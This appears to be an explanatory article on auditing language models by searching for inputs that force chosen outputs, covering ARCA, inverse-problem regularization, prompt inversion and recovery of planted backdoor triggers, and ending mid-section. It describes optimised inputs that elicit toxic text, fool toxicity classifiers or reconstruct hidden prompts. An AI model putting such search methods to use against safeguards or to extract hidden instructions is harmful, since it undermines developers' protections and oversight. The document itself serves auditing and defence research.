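# Searching for inputs that force a chosen output as a way to audit AI models

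## What does it mean to search for an input that forces an output?

A language model is a program that continues text. In most tests of such models, a tester writes an input, runs the model and reads the output. In an audit by input search, the auditor, someone who examines a model for unwanted behaviour, first chooses an output that the model ought not to give, such as an insult or a command that deletes files. A search program then looks for inputs that make the model give that output. The method appeals to auditors because some harmful behaviours are rare and can be triggered by inputs that no tester would think of writing. The main difficulty is that the search can usually find many different inputs that work, often strings that nobody would type, and it is then unclear what the auditor has learned about the model.

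### Tokens, probabilities and the two directions

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

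A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the output can vary from run to run. The chosen token is added to the sequence, and the model runs again for the next one.

Write x for the input, y for the target output (the text or behaviour the auditor chose in advance) and m for the audited model. If y is a text of n tokens, y_1 to y_n, the probability that the model gives y after x is a product with one factor per token:

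p_m(y|x) = p_m(y_1|x) × p_m(y_2|x, y_1) × … × p_m(y_n|x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

If the three tokens of a target have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the target's probability is their product, 0.36. Search programs generally use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the numbers from becoming too small to handle.

An input can "force" an output by making it the greedy output, where each token is the model's most probable next token, or by making it likely to be sampled. An output with a probability above one half is always the greedy one, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token must have a probability above one half and no other token can be more probable. But a greedy output can still be unlikely to be sampled. If it has three tokens, each ranked first with a probability of only 0.3, sampling would produce it less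 than 3% of the time.

The gap also appears in practice. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) trained small dialogue models on technical-support chats and searched for inputs that would make the models produce any of about 1,000 hostile replies. They found none under greedy decoding. But for more than half of the replies, they found an input that made the model give the reply a higher average log-probability per word than it gave to genuine replies in the test data. As a control, they ran the same search on replies that the models were known to produce and found inputs for 65% of them on one model and 83% on another, so a weak search is unlikely to explain why they found no inputs for the hostile replies under greedy decoding.

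Running a model forward, from x to y, takes little compute, but the model contains no procedure for computing x from y. The search therefore has to propose an input, measure p_m(y|x), change the input and measure again. It can't try every input, because GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens. An auditor who has the model's internal parameters can decide which changes to try by using gradients, which estimate how this probability would respond to a small change in the input. An auditor without the parameters can only query the model repeatedly.

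Inferring a cause from an effect in this way is an inverse problem. It is ill-posed, mainly because many inputs may produce the same output.

### Three tasks that share the search

The same machinery serves at least three purposes, and they differ in what counts as a right answer.

Sometimes an auditor has seen an output and wants the input that produced it. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a user complains publicly that a quiz model insulted the family, showing the insult but not the prompt. The model's developer would like to reconstruct the prompt, or prove that no prompt leads to those words and the report is a forgery. This task has a true answer, even if nobody can find it, because either the user typed a particular prompt or the exchange never took place.

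In other cases the auditor has not yet seen the model produce a chosen behaviour and asks whether any input will cause it. There may be no single correct input to find, since any input that works is a solution. A developer who wants to know whether the model can produce an insult may be satisfied with the first solution, but an auditor who wants to know under what circumstances the model would produce one will find some solutions far more useful than others.

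An example from Skapars and colleagues shows how different these two tasks can be. They measured the probability that GPT-2 would output "Your face is ugly" after different inputs. The probability rounded to zero at three decimal places after a direct request for an insult, and was about six in a million after the compliment "Your face is pretty." It rose to 0.391 after a jumble of English words and stray foreign characters that their search program had assembled. Anyone who assumed that the highest-scoring input was the original would wrongly conclude that a user had written the jumble.

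Their experiments also support this. The researchers took 30 recorded exchanges between people and chatbots, hid the inputs and searched for replacements that made the output at least as probable as the original inputs did. The best starting point was a copy of the output itself. The copy met that standard in 86% of cases before any search, and searching from it raised this to 99% but recovered none of the original inputs. The sample is small, but the results suggest that finding an input that elicits an output is unlikely to reveal the original input.

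The remaining task is to find a trigger, an input pattern that switches on a hidden behaviour. Someone who controls part of a model's training can plant one. An auditor who can guess what the hidden behaviour looks like can search for inputs that produce it and hope to find the trigger. There is again a true answer, because someone chose the pattern, although the auditor may never have seen it used. The auditor wants that exact pattern, to prove the tampering and help remove it. An unrelated string that produces the same behaviour is a false lead, and blocking it would leave the trigger in place. As a proof of concept, *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered six triggers from a deliberately poisoned model in under 1,000 search steps.

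Inferring a prompt from an output is often called "prompt inversion." The term covers both recovering the original prompt and finding a substitute, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the researchers counted.

### The first audits of large language models by search

Jones, Dragan and colleagues proposed using this search to audit large language models in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). Skapars and colleagues (2025) credit them as the first, to their knowledge, to propose auditing such a model through inversion. Earlier, He and Glass had searched for inputs that would make much smaller dialogue models produce outputs from a list of bad ones, changing one word at a time.

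Jones and colleagues added freedom on the output side. Their auditor can describe a property of the output instead of writing out the text, and the search then runs over input and output together. A scoring function φ(x, y) measures how well a pair fits the behaviour of interest. In their leading example, φ is high when the input begins with "Barack Obama" and is free of toxic words while the output is toxic. The aim is to find the highest-scoring pair in which y is also the greedy completion of x. That last condition either holds or fails, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a log-probability and maximised

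φ(x, y) + λ log p_m(y|x)

where λ is a weight. The first term favours pairs that show the behaviour, and the second favours pairs that the model would in fact produce. Searching over both sides helps with rare behaviours, because the program can move the output directly towards the target property without having to steer it through the input alone.

Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), fills the free positions in the input and the output with random tokens, then improves one position at a time while holding the others fixed. Trying every token in the vocabulary at a position would take some 50,000 runs of the model for a single update, so ARCA first ranks the tokens by an estimated score. It puts up to 32 random tokens in the position, one at a time, computes a gradient at each, and averages the results to estimate how every other token would score. For output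 positions, the gradient reflects how a token affects the tokens after it but leaves out how probable the token itself is, given the tokens before it. One forward run of the model gives these probabilities exactly, and ARCA adds them in. It then computes the true score for the 32 highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best. The search ends when the greedy completion of x is y and φ has passed a threshold, or after 50 rounds without success.

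On a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the search returned the input "Barack Obama is a legalized unborn", which the model completed with two words calling him a killer of children. The input counted as non-toxic because the scoring function scored each token separately and none of these is abusive alone, though the phrase as a whole already leans towards the accusation. Jones and colleagues used this crude measure because, when they put neural toxicity classifiers into the objective, the optimiser found input-output pairs that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. The search also found French and German fragments that GPT-2 continued in English.

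Results are easier to score when the target is fixed. For the names of the 100 sitting US senators, ARCA found a working input in 72% of attempts on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, did so in 58% and 50%. Longer targets were harder, and on toxic comments of three tokens every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those comments may be unreachable by any input, but a failed search doesn't show whether the output is unreachable or the optimiser is poor. Jones and colleagues therefore list certifying that a model lacks a given failure as an open problem.

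They also tried 100 of the GPT-2 inputs on the larger GPT-3. Four produced the same toxic output as on GPT-2, half produced the same first token, and 21 produced something toxic. This is some evidence that the inputs didn't work only because of a quirk of GPT-2, but the count of 21 is hard to interpret without knowing how often comparable unoptimised fragments lead to toxic output.

GPT-2 and GPT-J are small models that continue text and were not trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Later optimisers soon outperformed ARCA. One of them, GCG, which also appeared in 2023, was better at finding planted triggers. The formulation has lasted longer, and Skapars and colleagues built their 2025 method on an extended version of it. A problem that Jones and colleagues reported has also persisted. The inputs they found were "often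 unnatural or gibberish", and to get more readable ones they had to penalise improbable text and fix the opening words by hand.

### Possibility and disposition

Two of the senator results show why readability matters. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott" and "Russia USPS chairman" with "Ed Markey". Both inputs satisfy the search equally well, since each yields the chosen name. But a person might actually write the first, and it suggests that GPT-2 will often name Scott, who has left the office, when asked in various ordinary ways who governs Florida. Anyone can check that guess. It is hard to derive a comparable one from the second input.

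The claim that some input produces y is about what is possible, whereas a disposition, or propensity, is a model's tendency to behave in some way across a stated range of situations. Philosophers disagree about what it means to say that something has a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that fits this case well. They propose that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. A glass in protective packing would survive the blow but is still fragile, because it would shatter in enough other cases. A steel bar is not fragile, even though it might break in some contrived case. Barbara Vetter disagrees in part. She holds that a disposition is a kind of possibility, which one can identify by its outcome (breaking) without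 naming what triggers it. But she also holds that a thing is disposed to break only if it does so in a sufficiently large share of the relevant cases, so one strange case would not be enough to establish a disposition on her account either.

For a language model and a fixed target text the contrast can be put in symbols. The possibility claim is that p_m(y|x) is high for at least one x. The disposition claim concerns an average,

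Σ_x D(x) p_m(y|x),

where D(x) is the share of situations in which the input is x. (If the target is a kind of behaviour, the probability of any reply that shows it takes the place of p_m(y|x).) A model that insults its user after one ten-token string out of 10^47 satisfies the possibility claim. So does a model that insults everyone who asks for comments on a poem. Their averages are far apart under any D drawn from ordinary use.

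Some philosophers object to the proportion account because nobody knows how to measure proportions across infinitely many possible cases. An auditor has a similar problem and can only solve it by specifying D. Researchers who evaluate AI systems make a similar demand. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, and argue that a claim about a broad tendency has to generalise across the relevant real-world situations.

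In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) warn that a single score for a tendency depends on the mix of situations in the test. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red must choose the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A test made up of close calls would make a model look seriously biased even if it rarely chose wrong when the difference between the pots was large.

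An input search returns one input or a handful, and does not supply D. Which inputs it returns depends on the regularizer, the rule for choosing among all the inputs that fit. A rule based only on p_m(y|x) accepts any string with a high enough score. Other rules favour text that people might plausibly write, or stop the search before the input has moved too far from its starting point. Which of these rules, if any, make the recovered input evidence of a disposition?

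## Why does the search have no single right answer?

The idea of a regularizer comes from the mathematics of inverse problems, such as CT imaging. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much each ray weakens, and a program works backwards from those measurements to an image of the tissue. Most of the theory covers linear problems with measured data, so only part of it applies to a search over token strings. That part is enough to show why an auditor can't assume that only one input could produce a given output.

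### Existence, uniqueness and stability

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902. Under the modern definition in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025), a problem is well-posed if it has a solution for any data (existence), if it has only one (uniqueness), and if the solution changes continuously with the data (stability). It is ill-posed if any of these conditions fails. Hadamard's view, which has not lasted, was that only problems motivated by physical reality are well-posed, according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009). The same work states that reasoning from cause to effect is well-posed, while reasoning from effect to cause is in general ill-posed.

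*Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) illustrates three ways that systems of linear equations can fail. If there are more equations than unknowns, the equations may contradict each other and have no solution. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, many solutions may fit. If there are as many equations as unknowns, there may be exactly one solution, but a tiny change in the data may change it greatly.

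For token strings, existence is the easiest condition to satisfy. An auditor who limits the input to ten tokens has a finite number of candidates, so at least one gives the target output its highest probability. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so that probability is above zero. But even the best input may leave the target unlikely, and the auditor usually wants to know whether any input makes it likely.

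An input that forces a chosen output usually exists when that output is a single token. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. On three models of the time, the largest with 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that came next in the original text, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest. A few tokens that had ranked among the least likely became the most likely after four or fewer added tokens. These rates are lower bounds, because a better optimiser might have found inputs that theirs missed. Longer inputs should also reach more outputs. For a single attention layer, *When control meets large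 language models* (2026) gives a bound on reachability that loosens in proportion to the number of tokens the user controls.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove a much stronger result in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, but for a different kind of input. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If the input can be any embeddings, including ones that match no token, then each layer of a GPT-style model can produce any target vector. A layer returns its input plus a correction, which it computes from a rescaled copy of the input, so the correction can't exceed a fixed size. To produce a target vector b, the layer needs an input a that equals b minus the correction at a. The function that takes a to "b minus the correction at a" is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it maps at least one point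 to itself. That point is the required input. Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and 25 strings of random words, and found embeddings that produced all 45.

This result doesn't settle which outputs an auditor can force, because an auditor can type only tokens and lets the model generate its output step by step. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the result fails for step-by-step generation, even when the embeddings can be chosen freely. The model's first output vector becomes its next input, and the second output vector can lie only a limited distance from the first, so some pairs of output vectors can't be produced. Their proof is about vectors and doesn't identify any sentence that no prompt can produce.

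Stability is easiest to see in a problem from physics. A car's speed is the rate at which its distance changes, so differentiating a record of the distance gives the speed. Suppose the record contains a ripple one millimetre high that repeats a thousand times a second. The ripple would be invisible in a plot of the distance, but it adds an error of up to 6.3 metres per second to the speed. A faster ripple of the same height would cause a larger error, and there is no limit to how large the error can get.

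Strictly, the stability condition is trivial for token strings, because they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A practical version would still require the best input to stay the same if the auditor slightly reworded the target or the developer made a minor update to the model. If the target has a probability of 0.3910 with the best input and 0.3909 with the second best, a very small change could reverse their order, and the two inputs might share no tokens.

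### How many inputs compete

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n inputs of length n, so GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens but only about 1.3 × 10^14 possible outputs of three tokens. Under greedy decoding, each ten-token input leads to exactly one three-token output, so the average output has about 8 × 10^32 inputs that produce it. The inputs need not be spread evenly, and a particular insult might have none, but at least one output must have at least the average number.

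If the auditor ranks inputs by p_m(y|x) instead, exact ties may be rare and a single input may well score highest, but many others could score almost as high. About 110 billion inputs differ from a given ten-token input in exactly two tokens. If only one in a million of these two-token changes to the highest-scoring input left the probability of the target almost unchanged, over 100,000 other inputs would nearly tie with it.

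The same thing happens with continuous signals. *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* shows three quite different signals that become practically indistinguishable after blurring. For language models, *PTP* (2026) trains a second model to write prompts from responses. Sampling that model repeatedly yields several different prompts for one response, sometimes including the original. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) mainly shows that different inputs leave different internal traces, but it also notes that methods that work from the output text can reconstruct the input only approximately.

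### What a penalty does in the linear case

Linear problems show exactly what a regularizer contributes. For now, let x and y be lists of numbers, and let A be a matrix that turns x into y. Any matrix stretches or shrinks its input along certain perpendicular directions, by factors called its singular values, s. Recovering x means dividing y by s in each direction, which also divides any error in y by s. An error of size e becomes e/s, which is a hundred times larger if s is 0.01.

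The condition number of a system is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. A system with exactly one solution for any data can still be what *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) calls practically ill-posed if its condition number is large.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov gave his name to the standard remedy. Instead of solving Ax = y exactly, one looks for the x that minimises

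‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and α is a positive weight. The first term measures how badly x fits the data, and the second penalises large values of x. In each direction, the solution multiplies the data by s/(s² + α) instead of 1/s. This equals the direct answer times a filter factor,

s²/(s² + α)

which is close to 1 where s² is much larger than α and close to 0 where it is much smaller. Errors can no longer grow without limit, because s/(s² + α) never exceeds 1/(2√α).

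Suppose a matrix has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the true input is (1, 1). The exact output is (1, 0.01), but a measurement error changes it to (1, 0.02). Direct inversion divides the entries by 1 and 0.01 and returns (1, 2), so an error of 0.01 in the measured output becomes an error of 1 in the recovered input.

With α = 0.01, Tikhonov's method multiplies the first entry by 1/1.01 to get 0.99, and the second by 0.01/0.0101, also about 0.99, to get 0.02. The answer, (0.99, 0.02), is stable, because the measurement error now moves the second value by only 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.02. But that value is still wrong by 0.98, hardly better than before. The filter factor for the second direction is about 0.01, which means the penalty has shrunk the value implied by the data by about 99%, toward zero.

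Changing the preferred value makes this plain. The penalty can also measure the distance from some other point, such as (5, 5):

| Rule | Recovered input | Output from that input |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | (1, 2) | (1, 0.02) |
| Penalty on distance from (0, 0) | (0.99, 0.02) | (0.99, 0.0002) |
| Penalty on distance from (5, 5) | (1.04, 4.97) | (1.04, 0.05) |

All three inputs reproduce the observed (1, 0.02) to within 0.04 in each entry. The first value barely depends on the rule, because the data determine it. The second ranges from 0.02 to 4.97 and reflects the choice of penalty rather than a fact about the world.

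The choice of α also matters, and this weight should shrink as the data become more accurate. Bednarski and Roith cite a theorem by Bakushinskii about problems that violate stability in the strict sense. It shows that no rule can set α from the data alone, without knowing the size of the noise, and be sure to approach the true solution as the noise vanishes. The theorem doesn't cover finite problems such as a search over token strings, but an auditor who has to weigh a penalty against p_m(y|x) still has no noise level to set the weight by. Stopping an iterative search early can also damp the weak directions, much as a penalty does.

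### A penalty is a prior

The same formula has a reading in terms of probability. Let p(x) be a prior, the probability of each input before anyone considers the output. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each input given the output:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

Take the negative logarithm of both sides:

−log p(x|y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x) + log p(y)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it doesn't affect which input is best. The input that minimises −log p(y|x) − log p(x) is therefore the most probable input under the posterior. Here −log p(y|x) measures the fit and −log p(x) is the regularizer.

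Tikhonov's penalty is the special case in which both the noise and the prior follow a bell curve. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the entries of x have mean zero and standard deviation τ, multiplying the sum by 2σ² and dropping constants gives Tikhonov's expression with α = σ²/τ². We can use this formula to find the prior that a given α implies. In the worked example, the measurement error was 0.01. If we take that as σ, then α = 0.01 implies τ = 0.1, meaning that we expect the entries of x to be typically about 0.1 in size. They were actually 1. Under that prior, the posterior for the second entry centres on 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly ten standard deviations from the true value, so computing the whole posterior does not protect against a bad prior.

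A better prior, with τ = 1, gives α = 0.0001 and an answer of almost exactly (1, 1). This is partly luck, since the filter factor for the second entry is now one half and the measurement error happened to double the data. Unlike the single answer, the posterior shows how uncertain each entry is. The standard deviation is 0.01 for the first entry and about 0.7 for the second, so the data provide little information about the second.

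Leaving out the regularizer amounts to assuming a uniform prior, under which every input is equally probable in advance. An ordinary ten-token question is then considered no more plausible than a random jumble of code fragments of the same length. Nearly all of the 10^47 ten-token strings are jumbles, so it is no surprise that a search returns one.

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) attribute pseudoprompts to the missing prior. Pseudoprompts are unreadable strings that make an answer at least as likely as a natural question does. To avoid them, they add −log p(x) to the objective and use a language model as the prior. *BayesPO* (2026) minimises the same kind of objective to find prompts that work for several examples at once.

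The experiments in *BayesPrompt* only partly support the diagnosis. They used 371 questions with known answers and searched for questions that would make a language model with about a billion parameters produce those answers. One method, the 2023 optimiser GCG with the prior term added, still returned pseudoprompts when it started from random tokens. With the same objective, it produced far more natural text when it started from a question that another model had drafted by working backwards from the answer. The missing prior therefore can't be the whole explanation. The optimiser also has to reach readable inputs that score well under the prior, and it apparently didn't from a random start, so in practice the starting point acted as a second regulariser.

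### One most probable input can mislead

Even with a good prior and a perfect optimiser, the most probable input may be a poor summary of the posterior. In an example from *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018), an unknown number has a 0.1 probability of coming from a narrow bell curve around 0 and a 0.9 probability of coming from a wide one around 10. The narrow curve is so much taller that the most probable point is 0, although nine tenths of the probability lies under the wide curve.

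Something similar could easily happen with text. A posterior might give one peculiar string a probability of 1% and spread the other 99% evenly over 990,000 ordinary phrasings of the same request. Each ordinary phrasing would then have a probability of one in a million, making the peculiar string 10,000 times as likely as any one of them. An auditor who saw only the most likely string would conclude that the model gives the output after strange inputs, when the output almost always follows a normal request.

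The problem gets worse as the number of unknowns grows. In another example from the same notes, every unknown follows a standard bell curve around zero, so the most probable point is zero in every position. But with 1,000 unknowns, a typical draw lies at a distance of about 31 from that point, and draws near it almost never occur. Similarly, the most probable wording of a long text need not resemble the wordings that make up most of the probability.

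The most probable point is usually much easier to compute, and choosing it maximises the chance of being exactly right, which is what matters to someone trying to recover a particular prompt or trigger. *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (2014) argues that statisticians have undervalued it, and that it is a proper Bayesian estimate for linear problems with log-concave priors. But log-concave priors can't have several separate peaks, and there is little reason to expect a posterior over token strings to have only one.

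The alternative is to draw many inputs from the posterior. Nando Tezoh and colleagues do this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which starts with a readable question and proposes a small edit, such as replacing, inserting or deleting a token. It scores the old and new questions by multiplying each question's prior probability by the probability of the target answer, then compares the scores, correcting for how likely each edit was to be proposed. It accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a worse question, so it keeps moving instead of settling on one optimum. If it runs long enough, it visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability.

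The original question for the answer "Roger Federer" asked who had the most Wimbledon singles titles. One question the sampler drew for the same answer was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is clumsy but shows which topic leads the model to that answer. A language model judged the sampler's question the most plausible of four for 329 of the 371 answers. The other three questions came from optimisers that started from random tokens, so the margin partly reflects the sampler's better start. The comparison also used only the last question from each run, so it doesn't test how well the sampler covers the posterior. The evidence for good coverage is thin, because the algorithm accepted only about 2% of proposed edits and the runs that ended up in the same region had all begun with questions from the same drafting model.

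### What carries over to language models

A matrix has a fixed set of singular values that separate what the output determines from what it leaves open. A language model has no such set, so nobody can calculate a filter factor to show how much of a recovered prompt came from the regularizer. Gradients can't fill this gap because they are accurate only for small changes to the input, and swapping a token is not a small change.

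In imaging, measurements contain errors, and the analyst has to guess how those errors behave. In an audit, the auditor chooses the target output and so knows it exactly, and the model supplies p_m(y|x), so the likelihood needs no guesswork. This advantage doesn't make the answer unique. *Variational State-Dependent Inverse Problems in PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) reviews physical problems that stay ambiguous even with noise-free data. For linear problems with more unknowns than data, *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* proves that as the noise vanishes, the posterior becomes certain in the directions that the data determine but still depends on the prior in all the others.

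Under greedy decoding, an input either produces y or doesn't, so p(y|x) is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then gives p(x|y) = p(x)/p(y) for every input that works and zero for the rest, so the ranking among inputs that work depends only on the prior, p(x). Under sampling, p_m(y|x) also affects the ranking, but it may make little difference between inputs that produce y about equally often.

When the auditor has invented the target output, there may also be no true input to recover, so the search is closer to design. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) separates inverse problems, where a real cause produced the data, from inverse design, where an engineer looks for an input that optimises a chosen criterion, for example the wing shape with the least drag.

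In that case, the posterior still describes the inputs an auditor would collect by drawing from p(x), running the model on each and keeping only those that produced y. If the auditor sets p(x) equal to D(x), the share of real situations in which the input is x, these are the inputs that would lead to y in use. Then p(y), whose logarithm dropped out of the minimisation, is the average of p_m(y|x) over D, which measures the model's disposition to produce y. Finding the most probable input takes less computation partly because it doesn't require this average. Two models could have the same posterior, and so the same most probable input, even if one were a hundred times as likely as the other to produce y after every input.

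A regularizer is an assumption about which inputs matter, and different audits need different assumptions. A prior based on ordinary writing suits an auditor who wants to know what customers might see. It would assign almost no probability to a planted trigger made of random characters, so an auditor looking for such triggers would need a different prior.

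## How much of an input can be recovered from its output?

Researchers can test an inversion method on outputs a model actually produced by hiding the input that led to each one and counting how often the method returns exactly that text. The results depend mostly on how much of the model's computation the method can observe, which can range from the model's internal numbers at every token to a single line of text.

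### Hidden states keep the whole input

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The model computes its next-token logits from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, proves that the map from prompts to these last-token states is almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts produce the same state.

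The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and most later language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It also assumes that training starts from random parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same last-token state.

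The proof treats the squared distance between any two prompts' last-token states as a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. One setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts shows that the function isn't zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting, for example by making an attention head copy the first token that differs into the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero. Training doesn't undo this, because a gradient-descent step almost never maps a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume.

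Someone can still make two prompts collide, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the argument doesn't cover some common training practices, such as clipping gradients and updating parameters at low precision. Computers also round numbers, so whether the result holds in practice has to be tested. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, on six models and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart, against a collision threshold of one millionth. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits.

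Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt tries tokens in the first position until the state matches, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with 10^94 possible prompts. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including random strings, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a gradient search for the same task and concludes that GPT-2's last-layer states are as sensitive as the text itself.

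SipIt works because it can check one token at a time. The last-token state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

### What disappears on the way to text

The model multiplies its final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting probabilities determine the hidden state up to a linear transformation, which normally loses no information. A full next-token distribution should therefore identify the prompt as well.

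Much of that information lies in the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the next-token distributions before and after. Far from the replaced word, a measure that depends mainly on the most likely tokens showed almost no difference, but the stored digits of the probabilities still differed.

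Decoding discards nearly all of this information because it reduces tens of thousands of probabilities to one token. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the prompts "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to the answer "2". This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees only that the two prompts have different hidden states.

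Many responses to the same prompt can make up for the information lost in any one of them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that if responses are random samples from a model's full distribution, then on average no other prompt fits them better than the one that generated them, and under mild conditions none fits equally well. They tested this on sets of 10,000 number sequences from a model with a hidden instruction to love a certain animal. The true instruction had an average loss of 0.410 on sequences held back for testing, where lower means a better fit. Their own method reached 0.437 and named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while GCG reached 0.470 and never named it. The responses therefore favoured the true instruction over what the searches typically found, but the searches failed to reach it.

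### How SODA searches

Skapars and colleagues work between these extremes. In the October 2026 version of *GPT, But Backwards*, their algorithm SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam) uses the model's parameters and the output, but not the hidden states that the original input produced. It searches for that input by minimising one of two objectives.

The text objective applies when only the output text y is available and the model used greedy decoding. For a candidate input x′ it is

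Φ_text = Σ_i [max_a p_m(a|x′, y_1, …, y_{i−1}) − p_m(y_i|x′, y_1, …, y_{i−1})]

Each term is the gap between the most probable token and the token that appeared in y. The sum is zero when y is the greedy output of x′. The original input scores zero, but so does every other input with the same greedy output.

The logit objective applies when someone has also recorded the model's output probabilities:

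Φ_logit = Σ_i d(p_m(·|x′, y_1, …, y_{i−1}), p_m(·|x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}))

Here d measures the distance between two distributions. The second is the recorded one, so the search doesn't need to know x. The original input again scores zero. Because of the injectivity result, Skapars and colleagues expect every other input to score above zero.

Gradient descent needs quantities that can change smoothly, and tokens can't. A model represents each input token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. SODA replaces each one-hot vector with a softmax over adjustable scores, one per token, so that the model reads a weighted blend of tokens at each position. All scores start at zero, which gives every token the same weight. SODA divides the scores by 0.05 before the softmax, so a lead of 0.6 over every other token already gives a token about three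 quarters of the weight. (These settings are for TinyStories-33M, the small model of children's stories that Skapars and colleagues use for most tests.)

At each step, SODA computes the gradient of the objective and adjusts the scores with Adam, a standard optimiser that sets its steps from running averages of recent gradients and their squares. It then multiplies all the scores by 0.9. This weight decay halves the effect of an old adjustment within seven steps, so a token keeps a high score only while the gradients keep pushing it up. Like Tikhonov's penalty, the decay pulls values towards zero. Scores of zero give an equal blend of all tokens, so the decay doesn't favour any particular text.

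After each step, SODA takes the highest-scoring token at every position and runs the model on that string. If the objective is zero, up to rounding error, the search ends. Otherwise it continues, using two kinds of reset to escape dead ends. Every 50 steps, SODA clears Adam's running averages. It also omits Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero, so the steps after a reset grow to as much as three times their normal size if the gradient stays steady. Every 1,500 steps, it restarts the search from small random scores.

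SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens from the full logits of one output token. The rate fell to 20.0% without weight decay, to 44.2% without the resets, and to 45.5% when Adam's usual correction was restored.

### Recovery from text and from logits

To measure how much the observed output matters, Skapars and colleagues hid random inputs of one to three tokens and gave SODA 1,000 steps to find each one. They varied the length of the output and the number of logits recorded per output token:

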